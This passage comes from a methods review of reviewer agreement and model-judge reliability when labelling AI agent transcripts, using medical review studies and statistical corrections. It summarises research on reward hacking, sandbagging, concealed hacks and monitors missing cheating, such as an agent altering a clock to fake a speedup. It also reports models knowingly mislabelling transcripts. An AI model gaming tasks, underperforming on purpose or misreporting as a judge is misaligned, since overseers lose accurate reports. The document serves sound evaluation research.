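Only the number of reviewers made a statistically significant difference to agreement. Longer training made almost no difference, and the small teams with the best agreement had received the least training, a median of six hours. Reviewers who had read more records agreed no better, and possibly worse. The studies compared differed in many other ways, so these results don't show that training is useless, but they suggest that a second day of it is not worth the time.

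Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues think reviewers in a small team work closely together and come to share an idea of what counts as harm. That would explain why they agree, but the shared idea could still be wrong. None of the studies compared reviewers' verdicts with an independent source such as autopsies or direct observation of care, so nobody knows whether the small teams were more accurate.

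Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, combined several remedies. They recruited 67 experienced doctors to review 3,400 deaths at 34 English hospital trusts. The doctors had a day of training, written guidance, a structured form and continuing support from the lead researcher, and they discussed with an expert any death that might have been avoidable. For the 486 deaths reviewed by two doctors, kappa for whether the death was probably avoidable was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). Reviewers called 3.6% of all the deaths probably avoidable. If both doctors flagged deaths at that rate, each would have flagged about 17 of the 486, but only about 8 of the same ones.

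Forster and colleagues also found large differences among 30 physicians after standard training. They estimated statistically that one physician caught 6% of the true adverse events and another caught 93%.

None of this shows how the same reviewers would have done with different training. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing that. In Germany, doctors write reports on whether people who apply for a disability pension can work, and other doctors check whether the reasoning in each report is coherent. The researchers designed a three-day course for these checkers, with a manual, exercises and group practice on real reports. Afterwards, 26 newcomers rated three reports as sound, sound with gaps, or unsound. Their ratings matched 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.39. Ratings from an earlier group of 19, who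 had taken a less structured two-day course, matched 40% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12.

The apparent improvement was large but not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The researchers had not assigned doctors to the courses at random, and with only three reports, one unusually contentious case could account for much of the gap. The kappa of 0.39 was also well below the 0.7 the researchers regarded as adequate, although participants rated their confidence in using the criteria at 70% to 90%.

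### Written criteria

The German pension insurers also tried writing very detailed criteria. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2019) describes a manual with 22 specific questions and one overall question about the report's reasoning. Each specific question came with examples and a description of what earned each score. The researchers had hoped the manual would be clear enough to use without training, but the 19 doctors who applied it to 20 reports first took a two-day course.

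The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how similarly several people rank the same items. Agreement was 0.89 on whether the report used the standard form, 0.09 on how well it assessed the effect of the person's limitations on their working life, and 0.39 on the overall question. Detailed instructions produced close agreement when reviewers could look up the answer, but very little when they had to weigh up a doctor's assessment.

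*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) reports a similar gap for AI agents. Two reviewers read 200 commands that agents had issued. They agreed on 97% when asked whether the command carried out the intended action (kappa 0.69). When they also gave an opinion on whether the command was correct, kappa was only 0.17.

Finer categories tend to lower agreement too. The main part of DelegationBench has 156 short invented scenarios in which an agent is about to act for a user. In one, the user asks it to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the agent proposes either to move an image to the trash or to delete it permanently. Three computer science students independently chose whether the agent should act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for whether the agent should act and 0.44 for the choice among all four responses. The confidence intervals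 overlap (0.44 to 0.64 and 0.35 to 0.52), so the size of the drop is uncertain. Agreement on the reason for not acting was lower still, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.42.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, which sorts what agents do into 10 actions, such as planning and retrieval, and 46 sub-actions. Two of them used 30 sentences to find and clarify ambiguous definitions, then separately coded 20 new ones. Kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. The sentences came from research papers about agents, not from transcripts, and with only 20 coded, about three sentences probably account for the gap.

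| Study | Broader categories | Finer categories |
|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | 0.54 (act or not) | 0.44 (four responses) |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.87 (10 actions) | 0.72 (46 sub-actions) |
| Casey and colleagues | 0.76 (three kinds of honesty or deception) | 0.71 (eight kinds) |
| *SalamahBench* | 0.71 (two safety labels) | 0.60 (three safety labels) |

Kappa and alpha fell in all four studies when categories were split, although they didn't have to, because splitting a category reduces chance agreement along with raw agreement. A team can still collect the finer labels and merge them later, but it should publish the agreement for whichever level it uses in its conclusions. For example, a claim that agents often fail to ask permission needs good agreement on that reason, not just agreement that the agents should have stopped.

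Clear definitions also don't guarantee that reviewers will apply them as the author intended. In 12 of the DelegationBench scenarios, the description plainly left out a fact that the agent needed. Although the students had written definitions, a majority said the agent should request the missing fact in only 8 of these scenarios. In 3 the majority said it should act, and in the other the students split three ways. In another 12 scenarios, the agent proposed something the user hadn't asked for, such as moving a meeting when the user only wanted to hear about calendar conflicts. The majority still said to act in 8. Pochampally suggests that the students may have read the user's permission more broadly than intended. A developer who wants reviewers to treat such unrequested actions as violations has to write that rule explicitly.

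Rewriting criteria can make results from different years hard to compare. The share of deaths that Hogan and colleagues' reviewers judged probably avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012/13. Care may have improved, but between the two rounds the researchers also reworded the question about avoidability and changed the form in a way that drew attention to do-not-resuscitate orders. A team that revises its rubric between two versions of a model would have the same problem unless it applied the new rubric to some of the old transcripts.

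### Testing criteria on fresh items

Reviewers may agree on the examples they used to write a rubric only because they remember what they decided. In Nepal and colleagues' study of a career chatbot, the two coders avoided this by revising the rubric after 40 turns and then coding 200 new ones. On the new turns, 10 of the 12 codes had a kappa of at least 0.65. The coders also rated how sure participants sounded about their plans, from 1 to 5, and 99% of their ratings were within one point of each other.

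The certainty scale came with example sentences. A sentence full of hedges scored 1, a commitment with a condition scored 3, and a flat statement of intent scored 5. Coders had to rate the words themselves and ignore their overall impression of the person. This is probably a good model for rating transcripts, because reviewers can compare each sentence with specific examples.

Agreement was lowest on "challenge", the code for doubts that the chatbot introduced itself, with a kappa of only 0.34. This code also had a careful definition, under which a chatbot's question about a worry the participant had voiced counted only as a follow-up question. But coders still had to decide where an idea had come from.

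The researchers didn't report agreement for the first 40 turns, so the study doesn't show how much the revision helped. The same two people who had discussed the first round also coded the second. This was a fair test of whether their understanding carried over to new turns, but someone with only the written rubric might have coded those turns differently. Gao and colleagues also used the same two people in both rounds.

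### Discussion

The central question about discussion is whether it makes reviewers agree more with people who weren't part of it, and medical researchers have tested this directly. In one experiment, 13 physicians reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients whose lab tests showed serious problems, such as kidney failure or dangerously low potassium. Each physician rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. They then discussed the record with a partner, cleared up factual disagreements and rated both again.

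| Reliability of ratings | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause, partners compared with each other | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Cause, physicians from different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care, partners compared with each other | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, physicians from different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion made partners agree much more with each other but barely changed how well they agreed with anyone else. Partners agreed better with each other than with the other physicians even before discussing a record, so they had probably picked up each other's habits from earlier cases.

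This could happen with transcripts. Suppose Ana calls any false report by an agent deceptive, while Ben wants evidence that the agent knew it was false. Ana persuades Ben. In a separate pair, Carla starts with Ben's original view and persuades Dev, who started with Ana's. Each pair now agrees on every transcript and could report a kappa of 1. But the two pairs disagree about every false report that lacks evidence the agent knew it was false, just as Ana and Carla would have without any discussion.

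Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2009), in *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve*, found a similar gap on a much larger scale. In a Dutch national study, two physicians independently reviewed each of 4,272 hospital records. If they disagreed, they discussed the record, and a third reviewer decided if they still couldn't agree. Kappa between the two physicians was 0.64 before discussion. A second pair then put 119 of the records through the whole process, and kappa between the two pairs' final verdicts was 0.25. The researchers concluded that review by two physicians with a consensus procedure was no more reliable than review by one.

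The second figure has a wide confidence interval, from 0.05 to 0.45, but even the top of that range is well below 0.64. Agreement within pairs alone would have made the method look much more reliable than it was.

Discussion raised the number of adverse events the reviewers found. The two physicians had separately identified 592 and 621, and the final total was 663, according to an earlier account by Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessment of adverse events does not improve* (2008). Some of the additional events may have been real ones that one physician had overlooked, and others may have been doubtful cases in which the more suspicious physician persuaded the other. The totals don't show which were which, and there was no independent record of what had happened.

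A committee can have this problem too. The Dutch specialists in the study by Klein and colleagues decided every case together, but their rulings on preventability were much less consistent when a different member presented the case.

Discussion is most useful when one reviewer has missed something. If Ana says that the coding agent never ran the tests and Ben points to a test command at message 212, Ana should change her answer. Her new answer is more accurate, and anyone can check it against the transcript. If Ben instead persuades her that the agent's cheerful tone was innocent, the two of them agree more, but other reviewers have no new reason to reach the same verdict. Teams can distinguish these cases by asking anyone who changes a verdict to name the message that changed it.

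### Extra reviewers

Averaging the verdicts of several people who haven't talked to one another works differently. Individual slips partly cancel out, and the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts by how much:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of reviewers and r is the reliability of one reviewer, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between transcripts. If r is 0.40, then out of 100 units of variation, 40 come from differences between transcripts and 60 from individual reviewers' errors. Averaging two reviewers' scores halves the error to 30 units, so reliability rises to 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57. With three reviewers, the error is 20 units and reliability is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. With six, the error is 10 units and reliability is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80.

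| Reliability of one reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers | Six reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 16 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 3 |

A second reviewer adds the most when a single reviewer's reliability is around 0.40, and less when it is much lower or much higher. When single reviewers are very unreliable, even a large panel may not be enough. In the Ottawa study of hospital deaths, where a single rating had a reliability of 0.14, a panel would have needed 25 physicians to reach 0.80. Hogan and colleagues say that high reliability takes five or more reviewers per record, which they couldn't afford. If their kappa of 0.45 is used as r, the formula also shows that five reviewers would reach 0.80.

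The 13 physicians gained little from discussion. The reliability of their ratings of cause across pairs was 0.36 before discussion and 0.40 after it. According to the formula, averaging the ratings of two physicians who had never worked together should have raised it from 0.36 to about 0.53.

These calculations assume that reviewers make their errors independently. When reviewers share a bias, the formula includes it in the consistent differences between transcripts. In the example above, suppose that 15 of the 40 units come from a shared tendency to judge agents more harshly when the session ended in a crash. Only the other 25 units reflect how the agents behaved. With six reviewers the total variation is 50 units, so reliability is still 0.80, but only half the variation reflects the agents' conduct. Adding more reviewers would bring reliability closer to 1, but that share would never rise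 above 25 ÷ 40, or about 63%.

A bias that affects every transcript equally, such as all six reviewers scoring one point too high, doesn't show up in reliability at all.

Many verdicts are yes or no, so a team has to decide how many "yes" votes to require. Forster and colleagues estimated that their average physician recognised 64% of adverse events and wrongly blamed care in 17% of other cases. Nearly half of their cases were adverse events, and at that rate three "yes" votes out of three made it at least 95% likely that care was to blame. Two reviewers could not reach 95%, even when they agreed.

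Reviewers need far more votes to identify rare behaviour reliably. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception and that reviewers have the same error rates as these physicians. Three independent reviewers would all flag about 26 of the deceptive transcripts and about 49 of the honest ones, so a unanimous verdict of deception would be right only about a third of the time. With six reviewers, a unanimous verdict would be right about 97% of the time but would find only 7 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. A team that needs confident findings about individual incidents might accept that. More reviewers can't make up for a false-alarm rate of 17%, so a team that wants to know how common deception is would do better to improve the question it asks reviewers first.

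### A review procedure

Nobody has tested the following steps together, and researchers have tested several of them only in medicine.

1. Ask what the agent did, whether it caused harm, whether it broke an instruction and what it intended as separate questions, with as few categories as the conclusion needs. Evidence from AI material supports this, although most of it comes from short texts.
2. Have two people try the rubric on about 40 transcripts, discuss their differences and revise it. They should then code new transcripts separately, alongside someone who took no part in the discussion. AI researchers have used new items in this way. The evidence that partners agree better with each other than with outsiders comes only from medicine.
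3. Give reviewers about a day of practice. The evidence on length of training is entirely medical and gives little reason to go on longer. Transcripts offer a form of practice that patient records rarely can, because a team can build examples in which it knows whether the tests ran and show reviewers what they missed. None of the training studies above tried this.
4. Hide the outcome until reviewers have recorded a first verdict on the agent's conduct. The experiments that show why this matters used only medical cases.
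5. Collect independent verdicts before anyone talks, and publish the agreement between those. Reviewers can then discuss facts that one of them missed, but the team should keep the original verdicts. The case against relying on agreement after discussion has been tested only in medicine.
6. Use a pilot to estimate the reliability of one reviewer on each question, then choose the number of reviewers with the Spearman–Brown formula. One reader and some spot checks may be enough for whether a test ran, while a question with a reliability of 0.40 needs about six. The arithmetic applies to any kind of rating, but the warning that careful review may take five or more people comes from medicine.
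7. Spread each model's transcripts across several reviewers, as Hogan and colleagues did with each hospital trust's deaths, so that one severe person can't make a model look bad. They adopted this as a precaution and didn't measure its effect.
8. Have a second group put a random sample through the whole process and compare its final verdicts with the first group's. Only medical researchers have tested this, and the Dutch sample of 119 records left a margin of about 0.20 either side of the kappa. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many, or nearly 500 transcripts.

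## What human labels can establish when models do most of the grading

A team may be able to afford six independent reviewers per transcript for a few dozen transcripts, but not for thousands. Many teams therefore check a model judge against a small hand-labelled set, then use the model to grade the rest. Mistakes in the labels can therefore affect figures for transcripts that nobody has read.

### Forty hand-labelled transcripts

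Bloom is a tool that generates scenarios to test for a chosen behaviour and grades the results. A model judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and Bloom's main metric is the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more. To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, including blackmail and sycophancy, and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

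The correlation of 0.86 comes from only 40 transcripts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.73 to 0.93. It is also the highest of 11 results on the same transcripts, and the researchers had refined the judge's prompts by studying the Claude models' mistakes, which they think partly explains why those models did best. They also chose transcripts from across the range of scores. Blatant cases are easy to rank above blameless ones, so the correlation would probably be lower on a set of mostly borderline cases. Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed best at the two ends of the scale, but the correlation also depends on finer distinctions, such as which transcripts score a 6 and which a 7.

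The researchers ran a second check without human labels. They instructed models to show ten odd traits, such as flattery, and tested whether Bloom scored them higher than the same models without the instruction. It did for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read those transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect large differences, but little evidence of how well it scores borderline transcripts.

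Gupta and colleagues do not report how well two people agreed on the 40 transcripts, so the judge's 0.86 correlation with human scores is hard to interpret. If random error in people's scores limited the correlation between two people to 0.74, the highest correlation any judge could reach with either of them, even with no error of its own, would be about 0.86, the square root of 0.74. But if two people would correlate at 0.95, a judge at 0.86 would be a poor substitute for a second person.

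### Transcripts that nobody checked

METR's MALT dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of them, confirming 1,014 as benign and finding problem behaviour in 1,676. In 1,505 of those 1,676, the researchers had told the model to misbehave. The researchers presumed the other 8,229 were benign because they had neither prompted nor detected problem behaviour in them, and estimated that 6% of these labels are wrong.

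That would be about 490 mislabelled transcripts, compared with MALT's 103 confirmed examples of unprompted reward hacking, in which a model gets around the rules of a task to score well. The 490 could include other behaviours, such as giving up early, but they would still be almost three times all 171 confirmed unprompted cases.

Errors like these can make a good monitor look bad. If all 490 transcripts contained the behaviour a monitor was looking for, a perfect monitor would flag them all, and its false-alarm rate measured against the labels would be 6%. METR can handle a rate of only about 5% in its own evaluations, so it might reject a monitor that had made no mistakes. METR avoids this problem by testing monitors only on the reviewed transcripts. On those, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

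The 87% applies to the kinds of reward hacking that people knew how to find. The researchers found their examples through anomalous scores, model-assisted searches and keywords such as "cheating" and "hack", and reviewers then confirmed them. A hack that produced an ordinary score and used none of the keywords could easily have been left out of the test set, in which case missing it would not have lowered a monitor's score. Monitors also missed some obvious cases. One agent altered the clock to make its code seem to run 1,000 times faster. The model o4-mini scored that transcript 0 out of 10 for cheating and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

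Reviewers didn't have to infer intent for the sandbagging labels, because the researchers had instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform. They then had another model remove references to the instruction from Claude's reasoning text. But instructed sandbagging may not look like uninstructed sandbagging, and METR says that its examples are often obvious. When the researchers hid the reasoning text, monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging but stayed about as good at detecting reward hacking, which usually shows in the code.

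A model that grades one collection well may do worse on another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as reward-hacking detectors on 5,021 items from six sources. The best were about 93% accurate overall. But four of the strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and another collection of long tool-using sessions than on the other sources, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The sources also differed in their tasks and in how people had labelled them, so length may not be the cause. Some of the apparent mistakes could be errors in the labels, since long transcripts are harder for people to judge too.

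### Three reviewer models

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three different models read each transcript. The rubric for each test lists known ways to cheat on it, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and has a general category for anything else. The models also receive information about the intended solution, such as the official fix for a software bug, which makes it easier to spot an agent that reached the right result by an unintended method.

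Averaging the three confidence scores reduces the effect of one model's unusual score. If the models score their confidence that the agent cheated at 9, 2 and 1, the average is 4, below the threshold of 5 that CAISI used in its reported results. This removes a false alarm if the first model was wrong, but discards a real finding if the other two missed the cheating. CAISI's description of the system doesn't compare its scores with human verdicts, so it doesn't show how often the combined score is right.

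### Why people may agree with a judge more than with each other

People can agree with a model judge more often than with each other. In the study of disinformation by Cuevas and colleagues, for example, one coder for India agreed with the judge on every output but often disagreed with the other coder. One explanation is that the judge is more accurate than the people.

Suppose two people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a judge answers 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. The two people would agree with each other on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and each would agree with the judge on 77% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). Even a perfect judge would agree with each person on only 80% of questions, because it would disagree whenever that person was wrong.

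The rival explanation is that the judge has the same bias as the people but applies it more consistently. For example, 70 of 100 transcripts might be so clear that the judge and both people grade them correctly. In the other 30, the agent has written a confident and polished false report. Each person independently accepts two thirds of these reports as true, and the judge accepts all of them.

| | Independent errors | Shared bias |
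|---|---|---|
| Each person is right | 80% | 80% |
| The judge is right | 95% | 70% |
| Two people agree | 68% | 87% |
| A person and the judge agree | 77% | 90% |

In both cases, people agree with the judge more than with each other, but in the second case the judge is less accurate than either person.

If errors are independent, an analyst can work out accuracy from agreement alone, using 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where A is the agreement rate and p and q are the two raters' accuracies. In the first case, two people who agree 68% of the time give 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so each is right 80% of the time. In the second case, this method would put people's accuracy at 93% and the judge's at 97%. The judge's true accuracy is 70%, and an analyst could not detect the error from the agreement figures.

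Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new test with an established but imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which the new test detects 80% of infections and the established one 50%. If the two tests' errors are independent, comparing them gives the correct figure of 80% for the new test. If they tend to miss the same patients, the new test appears to detect 96%.

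In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), three models from three companies read the reasoning text behind 491 reward hacks and judged whether it admitted or concealed the hack. Each pair of models agreed on 93% to 97% of cases. A person who labelled 150 of the same cases, without seeing the models' answers, agreed with them on 87% to 93%. The models tended to agree more with each other than with the person, which could reflect a bias they share.

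The models classed 30% to 35% of the cases as concealment, and the person classed 24% that way. The published figures imply that in roughly nine in ten disagreements between a model and the person, the model flagged concealment and the person didn't. The models may have correctly flagged concealment that the person missed, or they may all have applied a lower threshold. If the person was right, a majority vote among the three models would usually repeat the models' mistake. A second human reader would show whether the first was unusual, but finding out who was right would require cases with a known answer.

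### Seeing someone else's verdict first

Teams often ask people to check a model judge's findings. This saves time, but reviewers see the model's answer before forming their own. In one case, crowd workers checked an automated scorer's findings about conversations between agents and accepted most of them, but nobody measured how many of those findings the workers would have made on their own.

A displayed number can shift people's ratings of chatbot replies. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowd workers rate replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. Some workers also saw a reference reply with a score of 100. Among workers who rated both qualities on one screen, the average rating was 72.9 for those who saw the reference and 58.9 for those who didn't. Those who saw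 it also agreed more on readability, with an intraclass correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.74.

When the two questions were on separate screens, raters who saw the reference reply again gave higher ratings. They agreed much more on coherence than raters who didn't see it (0.73 compared with 0.15), but slightly less on readability. Some of the improvement may be legitimate, because people who can choose any number need to know what the numbers mean, and a scored example helps show them. However, the ratings could also move closer together without becoming more accurate. The reference was a different reply with a high score, not another reviewer's verdict on the same reply, so the experiment doesn't show how much a judge's verdict on deception would sway a person.

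*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that an earlier verdict can override a model judge's own findings. Four judges had tools to inspect the files, databases and code that an agent had worked on. Each judge graded every task without a hint, then again with a note that an expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. Automatic checks determined the correct answers. In the worst combination of judge and task set, the false note led the judge to reverse 40% of its originally correct verdicts.

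In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as instructed, but still gave the agent a failing grade. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes to verdicts, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two judges changed their verdicts more often on tasks they investigated for longer. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the transcript overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

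A note asking the judge to check for a problem had much less effect than one asserting that the problem existed. A team that wants to pass on a suspicion can therefore ask the judge, for example, whether any command ran the tests, instead of reporting that an expert thinks the agent lied.

Warning the judge that earlier verdicts might be unreliable also helped, but it made the judge less responsive to good advice. With the warning, one Claude judge changed 5% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones, down from 18%, and fixed 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. If that judge were right about 90 of 100 tasks and a note contradicted it every time, it would lose about 16 correct verdicts and fix 3 wrong ones without the warning. With the warning, it would lose 4 or 5 and fix 1.

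Model judges can also give a wrong verdict because of how someone will use it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models in its experiments knowingly mislabelled transcripts.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

Even a judge that nobody has influenced will make mistakes, so the share of transcripts it flags is not the share that contain the behaviour. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction that an analyst would apply to a human reviewer's count, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of clean transcripts it passes:

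true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of transcripts, the corrected rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3%. Out of 10,000 transcripts, about 127 contain the behaviour. The judge flags 101 of those and 99 of the 9,873 clean ones, so about half its flags are wrong.

The result depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity, as the table shows for a judge that flags 2% of transcripts.

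| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 1.3% |
| 70% | 99% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 99% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 98% | 0% |

There are about 78 clean transcripts for every one that contains the behaviour. A change of half a percentage point in specificity therefore changes the number of flags by about 49, while a change of ten points in sensitivity changes it by only 13. The same imbalance made estimates of rare medical errors so easy to inflate.

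Estimating specificity precisely enough takes many human labels. Suppose people check 200 clean transcripts and find that the judge wrongly flagged 2. The best estimate of specificity is 99%, but the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. The corrected rate could then be between zero and 2.4%. Getting within half a point of the true specificity would take about 1,500 clean transcripts. A set of 40, like the one used to check Bloom's judge, would be far too small. Even if all 40 were clean and the judge flagged none, its false-alarm rate could still be 7%.

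Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty, and a method for deciding which kinds of transcript to label. In the 1.3% example, their variance formula implies using about 19 clean transcripts for every one that contains the behaviour. Clean transcripts are easy to find, but the 26 cases the judge missed are not. They are among the 9,800 transcripts it passed, so checking only the flagged transcripts would find none of them, and reading the passed transcripts at random would find about one in every 380.

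*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction in practice. A model judged whether 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers estimated its specificity from 94 pairs, of which it got 3 wrong. The false-alarm rate could therefore be from about 1% to 9%, and their published ranges allow for that uncertainty. An estimate this imprecise can be good enough when similar pairs are common, but it would be useless for a behaviour found in 1% of transcripts.

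*EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking on programming tasks, reports that METR found hacks in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%), and that METR's monitor missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean runs. Those rates imply that the monitor flagged about 15 hacks and 35 clean runs, or 6.4% of all runs. Correcting the 6.4% for both error rates gives 2.3% again.

The correction would not have been accurate with another team's error rates. On EvilGenie's tasks, GPT-5 as a judge also missed 16.7% of hacks, but its false-alarm rate was 1%. Using that rate for METR's runs would have produced a corrected figure of 6.6%, almost three times too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes the judge makes the same errors on both models. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is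 poor. If a judge had 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity, a one-point change in the flagged rate would change the corrected rate by ten points.

The correction can also fail when a judge finds nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged 0% of a batch of sessions with a deployed transaction agent. Either there were no problems or the judge could not recognise them, and only independent human data could show which.

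Teams can rely less on the judge's error rates if people label a random sample of the transcripts being counted. Suppose a judge flags 2.0% of 10,000 transcripts. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 2.2%, while people find the behaviour in 1.3%. Flagged transcripts seem slightly overrepresented in the sample, so an analyst can lower the human figure by 0.2 points, to 1.1%. The judge's mistakes don't bias this estimate because the analyst can use the random sample to measure how far its flags differ from people's labels. But a poor judge makes the estimate less precise, so people have to label more transcripts.

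*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a more elaborate method based on random audits. In simulations, the method remained valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of items.

### When the human labels are wrong

Random audits still treat the human labels as correct. So does the correction recommended by Lee and colleagues, who leave disagreement between people to future work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model judge's measured sensitivity then describes how well it agrees with the human labeller, not how often it is right.

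Suppose people label all 10,000 transcripts in the 1.3% example, catching 90% of the 127 real cases but wrongly flagging 2% of the clean ones, and their errors are independent of the judge's. They would label about 312 transcripts as containing the behaviour, and 197 of those labels would be wrong. The judge would have flagged 93 of the 312, so its sensitivity would appear to be 30% instead of 80%. Its measured specificity would barely change, at 98.9%.

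With these figures, the formula changes the judge's 2% to 3.1%, which is further from the true rate. The result is exactly the share of transcripts that the people flagged, because the correction converts the judge's rate into the rate that the human labellers would have reported. If that rate is wrong, collecting more labels from the same people will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure.

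Labelling errors can also push the corrected rate down. Suppose a team measures a judge's sensitivity correctly but estimates its specificity from supposedly clean transcripts, 1% of which contain the behaviour. The judge correctly flags 80% of those, and the team counts these flags as false alarms. The judge's false-alarm rate then appears to be 1.8% instead of 1%, and the corrected rate falls from 1.3% to 0.3%. The presumed-benign part of MALT has an estimated error rate six times as high, which is a good reason to test monitors only on the reviewed part.

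In these examples, the judge looks worse than it is, but errors that people share with the judge can make it look better. If people caught every real case but also accepted all 99 of the judge's false alarms, the judge would appear to have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 89%. The corrected rate would be 2.3%. This could easily happen when people see the judge's verdict before giving their own.

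An analyst can also correct for the labellers' errors, but the correction in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* assumes that the analyst knows how often the labellers make each kind of error and that their errors are independent of the judge's. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes a similar correction for medical tests whose results and reference standard both depend on unreliable expert readings. It uses the experts' kappa, so several experts must interpret the same material. A team validating a model judge can at least have several people label the same transcripts and publish how well they agree.

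To measure reviewers' error rates, a team needs transcripts with known answers. For intent, the nearest equivalent is a transcript like METR's sandbagging examples, in which researchers told the model what to aim for. Reviewers may do better on those than on ordinary sessions, where nobody knows the right answer. If a team uses human labels to correct the rate of deliberate deception in ordinary sessions, the result estimates how often those reviewers would call a session deliberate deception, which may not be how often it happened.
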